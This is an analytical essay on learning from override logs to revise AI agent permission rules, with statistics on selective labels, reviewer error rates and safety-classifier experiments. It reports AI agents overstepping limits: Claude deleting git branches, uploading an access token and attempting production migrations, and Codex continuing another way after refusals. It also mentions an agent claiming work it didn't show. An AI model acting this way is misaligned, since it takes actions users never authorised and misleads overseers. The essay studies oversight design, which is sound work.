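# Using override logs to revise the policies of AI agents

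## What an override log records and how it changes an agent

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or paying out money. Organisations that use agents often have a reviewer, a person who can check these actions, or at least those that could do damage. The reviewer approves some proposed actions, refuses others, and sometimes corrects or stops the agent. An override log records these decisions, their context and, if known, what happened afterwards.

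The log is a by-product of ordinary work and records where people and the agent disagreed, so it is an obvious source for revising the agent policy. The policy is everything that determines what the agent does: its trained model, its instructions and memory, and the permission rules around it. A permission rule allows an action, blocks it or sends it to a person. One possible revision is to stop asking reviewers about a kind of action they nearly always approve. Another is to forbid a kind they keep refusing. Whether the log justifies either change depends on what its entries mean, which can be hard to tell from the accepts and rejects alone.

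### The decisions in a log

Escalation means passing a proposed action to a person, who decides before the agent carries it out. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a mode in which a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the program goes back to asking the user. An escalated action has no verdict until the person reviewing it answers.

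An approval lets the action go ahead as proposed, and a denial stops it. A Claude Code user, for example, approves a command by answering "Yes" to a request to run it. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle such requests. One interviewee refuses every command that uses sudo, which runs commands with administrator's rights.

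A denial often doesn't mean that the agent was wrong. Another interviewee prefers to delete things by hand even when the agent's request is justified, so the log would show a refusal of a sensible action. The same person once refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues argue that permission systems should let people distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my passwords file") and ruling out a whole approach ("do nothing that needs my password"). A log that records only "reject" doesn't show which one the person meant.

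In a correction, the reviewer changes the agent's proposal and approves the changed version. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) gives the example of a support agent that drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit above its limit. A reviewer edits the wording, changes the amount and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment.

To interrupt an agent is to stop or redirect it while it is working, without waiting for a request. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues steps in when an agent claims to have done something but doesn't show the changes. In their survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents.

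Denials, corrections and interruptions are all overrides, because a human decision replaces the agent's. Approving an escalated request is not an override, since no rule had blocked the action. But when Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the user can override the block by finding the action in a list of recent denials and retrying it with manual approval.

Denials and lifted blocks call for opposite repairs. Many denials of one kind of action suggest that the rules are too loose or the agent's judgement is too poor. Many lifted blocks suggest that a rule is too strict or that the system applying it lacks information. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier is missing context about the user's infrastructure. If a company counts denials and lifted blocks together, it could loosen a rule and conclude that nothing had changed, because lifted blocks fell and denials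 rose by the same number.

### What a usable record holds

To revise a policy from past decisions, an analyst needs at least eight things about each of them.

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The proposed action, in full | Telling a $110 refund from a $4,000 one when both carry the label "refund" |
| What the reviewer saw | Judging the decision on the information behind it; a reviewer shown only the amount could not have caught a duplicate claim |
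| The rule that triggered review | Working out which cases could reach a reviewer at all, and which rule to edit |
| Policy version | Keeping decisions about last spring's agent apart from decisions about the current one |
| Reviewer | Separating one strict person from a general pattern |
| Time taken | Spotting approvals too quick for anyone to have read the request |
| Reason | Telling a wrong action from a badly worded one, or from a job the reviewer preferred to do personally |
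| Later outcome | Checking the decision itself against what happened |

Logs in use today tend to hold less. Claude Code can export an event for each permission decision. According to Anthropic's documentation, the event records the tool's name, whether the decision was an accept or a reject, and where the decision came from (a one-time yes, a "don't ask again", a no, a dismissed prompt, or an automatic decision). It includes the command itself only if detailed logging is on. For automatic decisions, it does not identify which rule or setting matched. It has no field for the reviewer's reason or for whether the action turned out well, although a separate event records whether the tool ran without an error. A separate trace, off by default, records the time spent waiting for a person. The equivalent event in Cowork, another Anthropic agent, includes the user's identity and the version of the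 desktop app but not the version of the permission rules, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*.

Counting rows in a Claude Code log can give a misleading picture of what people decided. In an interactive session, "don't ask again" produces one human decision, and later commands that match the saved rule count as automatic. In a non-interactive session, every later match carries the same label as the original click, so one choice can look like many human approvals. A decision that rewrites a command before letting it run counts as an accept, so the correction looks like an ordinary approval. Before version 2.1.216, the software also reported certain system failures and interruptions as rejections by the user, so a team's denial rate could drop after upgrading from an earlier version even if people's decisions hadn't changed.

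The export exists to track usage, cost and activity, so an organisation hoping to learn from overrides probably has to add its own fields. It would need to do so before the decisions happen, because nobody can reliably reconstruct a reviewer's reason six months later.

### Corrections that keep the decision and corrections that replace it

CHAP, the source of the refund reply above, is a draft open standard for recording work that people and agents do together. It records each correction in a structured form that includes the agent's draft, an itemised list of changes, the final version, the reviewer, the rationale, tags, the policies that applied and the time. An optional field, intent_preserved, is true if the reviewer kept the agent's decision and improved how the agent expressed it, and false if the reviewer replaced the decision. Shahid and colleagues point out that without this field,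 both kinds of correction produce records with the same structure.

The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. In one scenario, a marketing editor keeps rewriting the corporate openings of an agent's drafts. After two months, the tag for rewritten openings stands at 62%, and the next revision of the agent's prompt bans three kinds of opening by name. The agent had understood the brief, and only its phrasing needed work. In another scenario, a junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a contract that caps liability at 12 months of fees. A partner changes the cap to 24 months because the client belongs to a tier with its own non-negotiable terms. Advice about phrasing would not prevent a repeat; either the client's tier has to be visible at first review, or such contracts have to go straight to a partner.

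Suppose reviewers keep softening an agent's refund letters but leave the amounts alone. Even if the override rate is very high, tightening the permission rules would only give reviewers more letters to soften. If reviewers are changing the amounts, improving the wording won't help, and the company should look at its refund policy or at the information the agent has about each order.

It is not yet clear how well the field would work in practice. Reviewers have to fill it in, and they may find it hard to tell whether an edit preserves the original intent. In CHAP's own sample record, the reviewer makes a reply warmer and adds a sentence telling the customer that a goodwill credit has been requested. The record marks intent as preserved, but a finance department might well regard the new credit as a new decision. The scenarios are also only illustrative. Shahid and colleagues list empirical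 evaluation as future work, and they warn against treating overrides as automatic ground truth because reviewers can be inconsistent, biased or rushed.

### Four routes from the log to the agent

Once a pattern in the log looks convincing, there are four places to act on it. They differ considerably in how soon the change takes effect and how cleanly it can be undone.

Editing a permission rule is the quickest way to change an agent. When a Claude Code user chooses "don't ask again", the program saves a rule that applies from the next matching command. A written rule is also the easiest change to inspect and undo, since someone can delete the line, though deleting it doesn't reverse what the rule already allowed. The main danger is that a rule allows too much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users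 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node code to run, which in practice is close to allowing everything. A few approvals of harmless scripts are not enough evidence to justify a rule that broad.

Stored instructions and memory act almost as fast, the next time the agent reads them. CHAP gives the example of a lone developer whose log contains 31 false alarms from a code-reviewing agent, 22 of them traceable to one pattern in the codebase. The next version of the agent's prompt names the pattern. In another example, a company's question-answering agent asks the personnel department whether adoption counts the same as birth for parental leave. Someone taps "yes" within thirty seconds, the answer goes into the knowledge base, and the agent quotes it to every later employee who asks. Anyone who knows a stored answer is there can easily delete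 it. But this answer has become company policy, and if it were wrong, the agent would keep repeating it until an employee complained.

Instructions are also weaker than permission rules, because they influence what an agent attempts, while the rules determine what can run. Claude Code's classifier treats a boundary the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", as a reason to block. But it rereads the boundary from the conversation each time, so the boundary can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks in every mode.

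The third route is a learned permission model, which approves or blocks new actions in place of a person. The log can supply cases for training or testing the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes testing the company's classifier on 52 real cases of overreach, drawn from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. New overrides change nothing until the developers have trained, tested and released a new version of the model, which then changes many decisions at once. Going back to the old version is simple if the company kept it. Removing the influence of one mistaken override is harder because no single line contains it, and the developers may have to retrain the model without that case.

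Retraining the agent's own model on the log is the slowest route because it needs a prepared dataset, a training run and new tests. It is also the hardest to reverse selectively, because a company cannot remove one bad lesson the way it can delete a rule. It can return to the earlier model, but then it loses all of the new one's improvements. However, retraining might improve the agent's proposals themselves, including in situations for which nobody thought to write a rule.

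For most patterns, it seems sensible to start with a reversible change that fits the kind of override, such as an instruction for a problem with how the agent expresses itself or a narrow rule for an action that reviewers consistently refuse. This doesn't settle when a pattern is convincing enough to act on.

### A month of refunds

Suppose a customer-service agent proposes 10,000 refunds in a month. A permission rule issues the 8,000 under $100 automatically and sends the other 2,000 to reviewers, who approve 1,940 and deny 60. Later checks find that 10 of the approved refunds went to customers who had no right to the money.

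The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of actions a person could have overridden. Here that is 60 out of 2,000, or 3%. Dividing by all 10,000 proposals would give 0.6%, which understates the rate because reviewers had no chance to refuse the other 8,000. The 10 wrongful refunds are about 0.5% of those approved.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. A denial rate therefore depends on what people are judging and how they judge it, as well as on the agent.

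Two people at the refund company disagree about what the 3% override rate shows. A manager takes it to mean that reviewers almost always agree with the agent, and wants to raise the $100 limit and free the reviewers for other work. A colleague wants to lower the limit because 60 bad refunds were stopped and 10 were missed in the same month.

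## What the log leaves out

The colleague at the refund company counts 60 bad refunds stopped, which assumes that every denial was right. The company checked the refunds that reviewers approved, but nobody checked whether the 60 customers who were denied had a right to their money. The manager's case is also incomplete, because the 3% override rate covers only the refunds that reached a reviewer, and the agent paid out four times as many without review.

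A case appears in the log with a known outcome only if the agent attempts the action, a permission rule sends it to a person, the person approves it, and someone finds out what happened. Each of these conditions can exclude cases for reasons related to risk, so the cases with known outcomes may be quite different from those a new policy would face.

### The four filters

A log of proposals doesn't record what the agent never proposed. If the refund agent wrongly told 300 customers that they didn't qualify, no reviewer would see those cases, and the override rate would still be 3%.

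The actions an agent attempts also depend on the model behind it. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which Claude took more initiative than the user intended, such as deleting remote git branches (shared lines of work on a codebase) after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempting migrations on a production database. A more cautious model might never try these things. A team that based its rules on that model's log would have no evidence about database migrations when it switched to a less cautious version.

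Permission rules then determine which attempts a person sees. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. People who switch off the prompts are probably not typical. Some may be working in a disposable environment where nothing important can break, and others may just be impatient. The remaining human decisions therefore come disproportionately from people who still want to be asked.

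The reviewer's decision then determines whether there will be an outcome at all. Whatever a denied command would have done stays unknown.

Even after an approval, the organisation may not learn whether the action was right. Claude Code records whether a tool ran without an error, so an error-free deletion of the wrong folder would count as a success. A refund company might rely on complaints, but a customer refunded by mistake has little reason to complain. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how the recorded outcome is often a stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of their medical need. The stand-in can be wrong even if the organisation records it for every case.

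### Selective labels

Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge released that defendant. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to selected patients, estimates of how well another test detects it can be wrong.

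A model trained on the surviving cases estimates a different probability from the one its developers want. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express the difference in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Let X be the recorded features of a case, Y its outcome, and D = 1 the decision that allows the outcome to be observed. The developers want P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the features. Training on observed outcomes gives them P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability given both the features and a person's decision to let the case through. The difference can matter a great deal if the model is to replace the company's reviewers, but it may not matter much if the model will work alongside them.

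Suppose 200 of the escalated refunds are for damaged phones. Reviewers can see the customers' photographs, but the log stores only the product and the amount. The reviewers deny 40 claims because the photographs came from the internet, and they approve 160, one of which turns out to be wrongful. A model trained on the approved claims estimates that about 0.6% of refunds for damaged phones are wrongful. The company then lets the model issue these refunds without review. If all 40 denied claims were fraudulent, the true rate is 41 in 200, or 20.5%.

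Storing the photographs would help, but De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that selective labels cause trouble even when the log holds everything the reviewer saw. In New Hampshire, defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases such a defendant, the records contain no outcomes for them, and a model has to extrapolate from people accused of other crimes. Reweighting can't fix this, because it works by giving more influence to the few approved cases of a kind that people rarely approve, and here there are none.

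When reviewers deny an action, the log has no outcome for it, and it is a mistake to fill that blank with a zero for harm. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) examines the same mistake in medicine, where researchers often record patients without a test result as free of the disease. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records could recommend testing women less often than men and make the shortfall worse. Similarly, if reviewers deny every attempt by an agent to drop a production database, the filled-in log will show no harm from that action, and a model trained on it would rate dropping databases among the safest things the agent does.

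Chang and Wiens propose filling the blanks with estimates instead. Their algorithm first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate the results of untested ones. It then refits the model to the real and estimated results, accounting for how likely each patient was to get a test, and repeats this until the estimates settle. In simulations and a sepsis task built on clinical data, it narrowed the performance gap between groups without lowering overall accuracy. But it assumes that the recorded features are enough to predict the disease, and it too gives no information about patients who had no chance of a test.

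### Between 10 and 70

Even without a model, the refund company can calculate the fewest and the most refunds that would have been wrongful if it had issued all 2,000 that were escalated. The total would include the 10 already known to be wrongful. The 60 denied refunds would have added none if every one of those customers was owed the money, and 60 if none were. So between 10 and 70 of the 2,000 would have been wrongful, or 0.5% to 3.5%. Another year of the same log wouldn't narrow the range, because each month would bring new denials with unknown outcomes.

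The two ends of the range are three percentage points apart, the same as the override rate. If the question is what would have happened had reviewers approved everything, the cases with no outcome are the ones they denied. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts, which would leave a fairly narrow range. They reject 39% of plans, which would leave a range 39 points wide, and we could learn very little from the log alone about the effect of no longer asking for approval. Both ranges also depend on someone having correctly established the outcome of every approved action, which is an optimistic assumption.

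None of this covers the 8,000 refunds under $100. The company issued them all, so it could investigate any of them, but it has checked none. Including them gives between 10 and 8,070 wrongful refunds out of 10,000, or 0.1% to 80.7%. Nobody believes the upper figure, given what is generally known about customers, but nothing in the override log rules it out. Checking a few hundred of these refunds at random would narrow the range more than any reanalysis of the reviewers' decisions.

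Narrowing the range for the escalated refunds requires either more outcome data or an assumption. A few such assumptions are well studied, and they fail in different circumstances.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

If two reviewers receive similar cases and one of them approves more, the extra approvals show the outcomes of cases that the stricter reviewer would have rejected. Economists use this idea to study judges and other officials. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for the method, explains that organisations often assign cases at random to be fair, or almost at random because staff rotate through shifts.

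Say the company assigned its 2,000 escalated refunds at random, 1,000 to each of two reviewers. The strict reviewer denied 50 and the lenient one 10. Later checks found one wrongful refund among the strict reviewer's 950 approvals and nine among the lenient reviewer's 990. The two groups of claims started out alike, so the lenient reviewer's 40 extra approvals seem to have included about eight extra wrongful refunds. On this estimate, about one in five of the claims the two would have decided differently was wrongful, so the strict reviewer's extra denials mostly turned away customers who deserved the money.

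The lenient reviewer's pile also narrows the estimate of wrongful claims among all 2,000 escalated refunds. It contains at least nine wrongful claims and at most 19, because it is still unknown whether the 10 claims that even this reviewer denied were wrongful. If the other pile is similar, the total is between 18 and 38, compared with 10 to 70 before. Chance could easily shift counts this small, and a real analysis would have to allow for that.

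The method assumes that claims are assigned to reviewers as good as randomly, and that the assignment affects the outcome only through the decision to approve or deny. A company breaks the first assumption if it sends suspicious claims to its most experienced reviewer. It breaks the second if one reviewer also calls customers and talks some of them out of false claims. The extra approvals can be read as the cases on which two reviewers differ only if the lenient reviewer would approve everything the strict one does.

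The first condition doesn't hold for many agents. A programmer using Claude Code usually reviews the actions of their own agent on their own project, so a lenient programmer and a strict one may see completely different commands.

Reviewers also have to differ enough in their decisions. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) studies a related method, which uses a source of variation such as assignment to put bounds on the effects of a choice. In its simulations, the bounds were wide when the variation had little influence on the choice, and they became much less useful when there were more options than distinct levels of variation. Two reviewers who deny 2.9% and 3.1% of refunds would reveal almost nothing about each other's denials. Two reviewers may also be too few if they can approve, deny or correct.

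### Learning from cases on which experts agree

When no reviewer ever approves a certain kind of action, there are no lenient reviewers whose approvals could show how it turns out. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using the experts' refusal as the label for cases that almost all of them would refuse, and the observed outcome as the label for other cases.

Usually only one expert has assessed each case, so agreement among experts has to be inferred. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) trains a model to predict the experts' decisions and looks for cases that it predicts with at least 95% confidence. A confident prediction might still reflect the habits of a single expert who handles most cases of that kind. The method therefore estimates how each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted for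 slightly more. If one or two experts account for most of the change, the method doesn't treat the case as agreed.

They applied the method to 46,544 calls made to the child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between 2010 and 2014. Call workers decided which reports to investigate. The county's deployed model predicts whether an investigation will lead to the child's removal from home, and the researchers' comparison model used removal within two years as its label. But many children at risk need help other than removal. A model trained only on removals gave low priority to cases in which investigators confirmed the allegation or offered the family services. Adding the decisions workers agreed on substantially improved the ranking of those cases, and the model still predicted removal about as well.

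This is good evidence that call workers knew things the official outcome didn't record. It is weaker evidence that agreement solves the problem of selective labels, because the researchers could test the models only on calls that workers chose to investigate. In their 2018 work with data from the same hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues found few calls that a model could confidently predict workers would dismiss, so adding agreed labels barely changed its measured performance. An agent's log with a 3% denial rate might have the same limitation, apart from a few actions that reviewers refuse immediately.

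The method also assumes that experts who agree are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this with simulated triage decisions on real emergency-department records. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who needs priority above one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A model trained on hospital admissions alone scored about 0.80. In one scenario, all the simulated experts wrongly turned away 72% of one group of younger patients. Adding the decisions the experts agreed on still raised the score to 0.86, because their mistakes were too inconsistent to count as agreement. The method also worked when every expert turned away 80% of the women who needed priority.

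The method broke down when all the experts turned away every woman. Their shared bias was indistinguishable from expertise, so the model learned it, and its AUC fell from 0.795 to 0.602. The researchers suggest checking whether the added labels sharply change how often the model selects members of each group. In the failed case, the gap between men's and women's selection rates changed by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other biased scenarios. Such a shift is only a warning sign, because better labels can also cause one by correcting earlier unfairness.

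A team of programmers could cause the same failure without prejudice against people. If everyone on the team refused sudo commands out of habit, the method would learn that these commands are always wrong, and nothing in the team's log could show otherwise.

### Limiting what the hidden cases could be

A company that doesn't trust its reviewers' agreement can report a range and state how far it thinks the hidden cases might differ from the visible ones. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) does this with a limit called Γ (gamma). It assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of a bad outcome in hidden cases are between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in visible ones. Setting Γ to 1 assumes that the reviewer's decision carries no information about the outcome beyond those features.

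Ten of the 1,940 approved refunds were wrongful, so the odds were 10 to 1,930. If the escalated refunds are alike apart from the reviewer's decision, setting Γ at 20 means the odds for denied refunds are at most 20 times as high. At most about six of the 60 denied refunds would then have been wrongful, and the total for all 2,000 would be between 10 and 16, instead of between 10 and 70 with no limit. But Γ would have to be at least 193 for even half of the denials to have been correct. Reviewers presumably deny refunds because something looks wrong, so a limit of 20 may be far too low. Mansouri requires the limit to come from outside the log, for example from domain knowledge or additional outcomes.

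Missing outcomes can also reverse a comparison between two models. In Mansouri's example, one model always predicts "no" and another always predicts "yes". Outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the population, and those are split evenly, so each model is wrong in half the visible cases. If all the hidden outcomes are "no", the first model's average loss in the worst half of cases is 0.25 and the second's is 1. If they are all "yes", the figures swap. A larger sample of the same kind couldn't show which model is safer.

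Recovering some of the hidden outcomes helps, especially if the company chooses them well. Mansouri ranks cases by how uncertain the outcome is and how much it would change the loss, relative to the cost of finding out. In a test on loans whose repayment was known but deliberately concealed, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median 61% of the ambiguity about large losses, under the stated limit. Recovering the same share at random removed 16%. For the refund company, this would probably mean investigating a denied $4,000 claim before a denied $110 one. Investigation can settle whether a customer had a right to a refund, but without running a blocked command somewhere safe, it is often harder to tell what it would have done.

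Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) compares decision rules by their errors in each of two groups and by how differently they treat the groups. It fills in every missing outcome as if the current rule had been right. If an alternative still makes fewer errors in both groups, without treating them more unequally, it is better whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof requires some visible outcomes of both kinds for every type of case, so it doesn't extend to actions that reviewers always refuse.

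The same reasoning can settle part of the dispute at the refund company. Suppose the manager wants to raise the limit to $200, that 1,200 of the escalated refunds fall between $100 and $200, and that reviewers denied 20 of them. Even if all 20 denials were right, issuing those refunds would have cost at most $4,000. If each review costs $5, the company spent $6,000 reviewing the 1,200. On these figures the manager is right, even though nobody knows whether any of the 20 customers were cheating.

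The calculation would fail if customers learned that the company pays claims of $199 without questions, and raising the limit would also end the human decisions that might reveal this change. The colleague's proposal to lower the limit is harder to assess because the log has no human decisions about refunds under $100. A stricter rule may also change what the agent does. For example, the agent might offer two small refunds after a reviewer refuses a large one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a log with no record of what an agent does after such a refusal can only be used to put bounds on the resulting harm.

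### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Anthropic has published a comparison whose result could change if the missing cases were included. The comparison covers Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, some with manual approval and some in auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At severity 7 or above on a 10-point scale, which includes deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also had the higher rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

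But these are percentages of the sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged for review, and only from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. They show only that, among these sessions, serious unrequested harm was more than twice as common under manual approval. To learn which mode produces more of this harm per session, one would have to multiply each percentage by the share of sessions flagged in that mode, and Anthropic doesn't give those shares.

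The table shows how much they matter for different numbers of flagged sessions in auto mode. For manual mode, it uses a hypothetical 100 flagged sessions per 10,000, about six of which would contain serious unrequested harm.

| Auto-mode sessions flagged per 10,000 | Flagged manual sessions with serious harm, per 10,000 | Flagged auto-mode sessions with serious harm, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 1.2 |
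| 100 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| 263 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 400 | 6.3 | 9.6 |

If the pipeline flags auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the order reverses. This could happen even if the grading is sound, because Anthropic says that auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption, and a longer session has more opportunities to trigger a flag. If many of the extra flags were for harmless behaviour, they would also lower the percentage of flagged sessions with serious harm. If the pipeline instead flags auto-mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true advantage of auto mode is larger than the published figures suggest.

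Auto mode would more likely than not still do better, since it also did better in Anthropic's separate experiment with planted dangerous commands, which doesn't depend on flags. Anthropic could easily strengthen the field comparison by publishing the flagging rates. Those rates would still leave out any harm in sessions the pipeline missed, which Anthropic could estimate by grading a random sample of unflagged sessions from each mode.

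The people in the two groups may also have differed. Auto mode didn't become the default until August 2026, so those who used it in May and June had mostly chosen it, and they may have been doing safer work or been better at giving instructions. The change of default offers a fairer test because it moved many people to auto mode without their asking for it. Anthropic could compare harm per session in the same accounts before and after the switch, although it would have to allow for any new models released in the meantime.

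## How far a reviewer's decision can be trusted

Few organisations will ever recover most of the missing outcomes, so most judge an agent largely by its reviewers' decisions. But reviewers approve some bad actions and deny some good ones. As with positive results on an imperfect medical test, you can learn little from the number of denials until you know how often reviewers make each kind of mistake.

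### Two error rates

Let s be the catch rate, the share of bad actions that reviewers deny, and let f be the false-denial rate, the share of good actions that they deny. If a share p of the escalated actions is bad, the denial rate q is

q = ps + (1 − p)f.

The first term counts bad actions caught and the second counts good actions refused. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

Claude Code users deny 3% of permission prompts. Suppose they deny 13.6% of bad actions, a figure from an experiment described below. The estimated share of actions that are bad then depends almost entirely on how often users deny good ones.

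| False-denial rate (f) | Share of actions that are bad (p) | Share of denials that were right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 15.9% | 72% |
| 2% | 8.6% | 39% |
| 2.5% | 4.5% | 20% |
| 3% | 0% | 0% |

So the same 3% denial rate could come from an agent that never proposes anything bad or from one whose requests are bad more than a fifth of the time. Nobody watching users at work could tell a false-denial rate of 2% from one of 3%, so we can learn almost nothing about the agent from the denial rate alone. We could learn more if reviewers were better. If they caught 90% of bad requests, at most 3.3% of the agent's requests could be bad.

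At the refund company, later checks found that 10 of the refunds reviewers approved were wrongful. If all 60 of the reviewers' denials were right, they caught 60 of 70 wrongful claims, or 86%. If only 30 were right, they caught 75% and refused 1.5% of the honest customers, and if none were right, they caught no wrongful claims. The manager and the colleague could settle much of their argument by investigating the 60 customers who were denied refunds.

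### One dangerous command per session

The 13.6% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

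The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

The testers would also have added very little as a second check, because most of the dangerous commands they caught were ones the classifier would have blocked anyway. They caught nearly 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but just six, or about 5%, of the 116 that it missed.

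Programmers might do better in their own work, where their own files are at stake. The testers could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a purpose-built environment would do real damage, and people doing paid tests may want to finish quickly. But other differences may have helped the testers. They knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many harmful actions look like sensible steps towards the user's goal. It isn't obvious which of these differences matters most, so it seems safest to treat the result as strong evidence that catch rates can be very low, but weak evidence about the rate in any particular team.

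The decline over a session is less certain than the average, because testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. If the decline is real, it could make an agent appear to be improving. Suppose 8.6% of an agent's requests are bad all day and reviewers refuse 2% of the good ones. If the share of bad requests they catch falls from 17% to 5%, the denial rate drops from 3.3% to 2.3%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

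Something similar may have happened on a larger scale. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. We can't tell from these figures whether Claude became more careful, users became less careful, or the company counted differently.

Users do object in other situations. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The denial rate is a weighted average of s and f, so if users reject bad plans more often than good ones, they must reject at least 39% of the bad ones, almost three times the testers' catch rate for dangerous commands. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something different, but the figure makes it unlikely that people simply approve whatever an agent proposes.

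### Approving actions nobody asked for

Anthropic didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives enough information to estimate both error rates. In this study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Its tasks required 11 of its 18 actions, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

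One group decided on every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Person decides everything | Model decides first | Person writes rules first |
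|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when shown | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The first group denied about 60% of the overreaching actions and about 6% of the necessary ones, or about 27% of all actions. An analyst who assumed that every decision was correct would conclude that 27% of the assistant's actions were overreach. The true share was seven in 18, or 39%, which matches the formula's result of (27 − 6)/(60 − 6). Yan knew which actions were overreach because the study followed a script, but an ordinary team would have to find the error rates some other way.

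The catch rate also varies a lot between actions. In the first group, 79% of people refused to let the assistant post publicly that they were travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight. Many of those who allowed the call probably thought it was helpful. Yan counts an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, but someone may still be glad the assistant did it. Before estimating s, a team has to decide whether a bad action is one the user didn't request, one the user wouldn't want, or one that causes harm.

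The third group did surprisingly badly for people who had written rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The group's 66.8% approval rate is not quite comparable with the others, because people who chose "never" for a kind of action saw no prompts about it, and those who did see prompts may have been more permissive to begin with. That can't explain why the group let through more overreach in total, even after counting everything its rules blocked.

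The adjusted difference in blocking between the first and third groups was 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32. Yan added participants to the third group after the initial random assignment, but the difference was similar without them. The study can't show what caused the difference, and a scripted day with no real money at risk may be a poor guide to how people behave over months. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so asking reviewers how well they are supervising an agent probably won't reveal much.

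### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Some of the best evidence on decisions with real consequences comes from bail hearings. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 12% of the cases where it recommended release, 54% of those where it recommended detention, and 18% overall.

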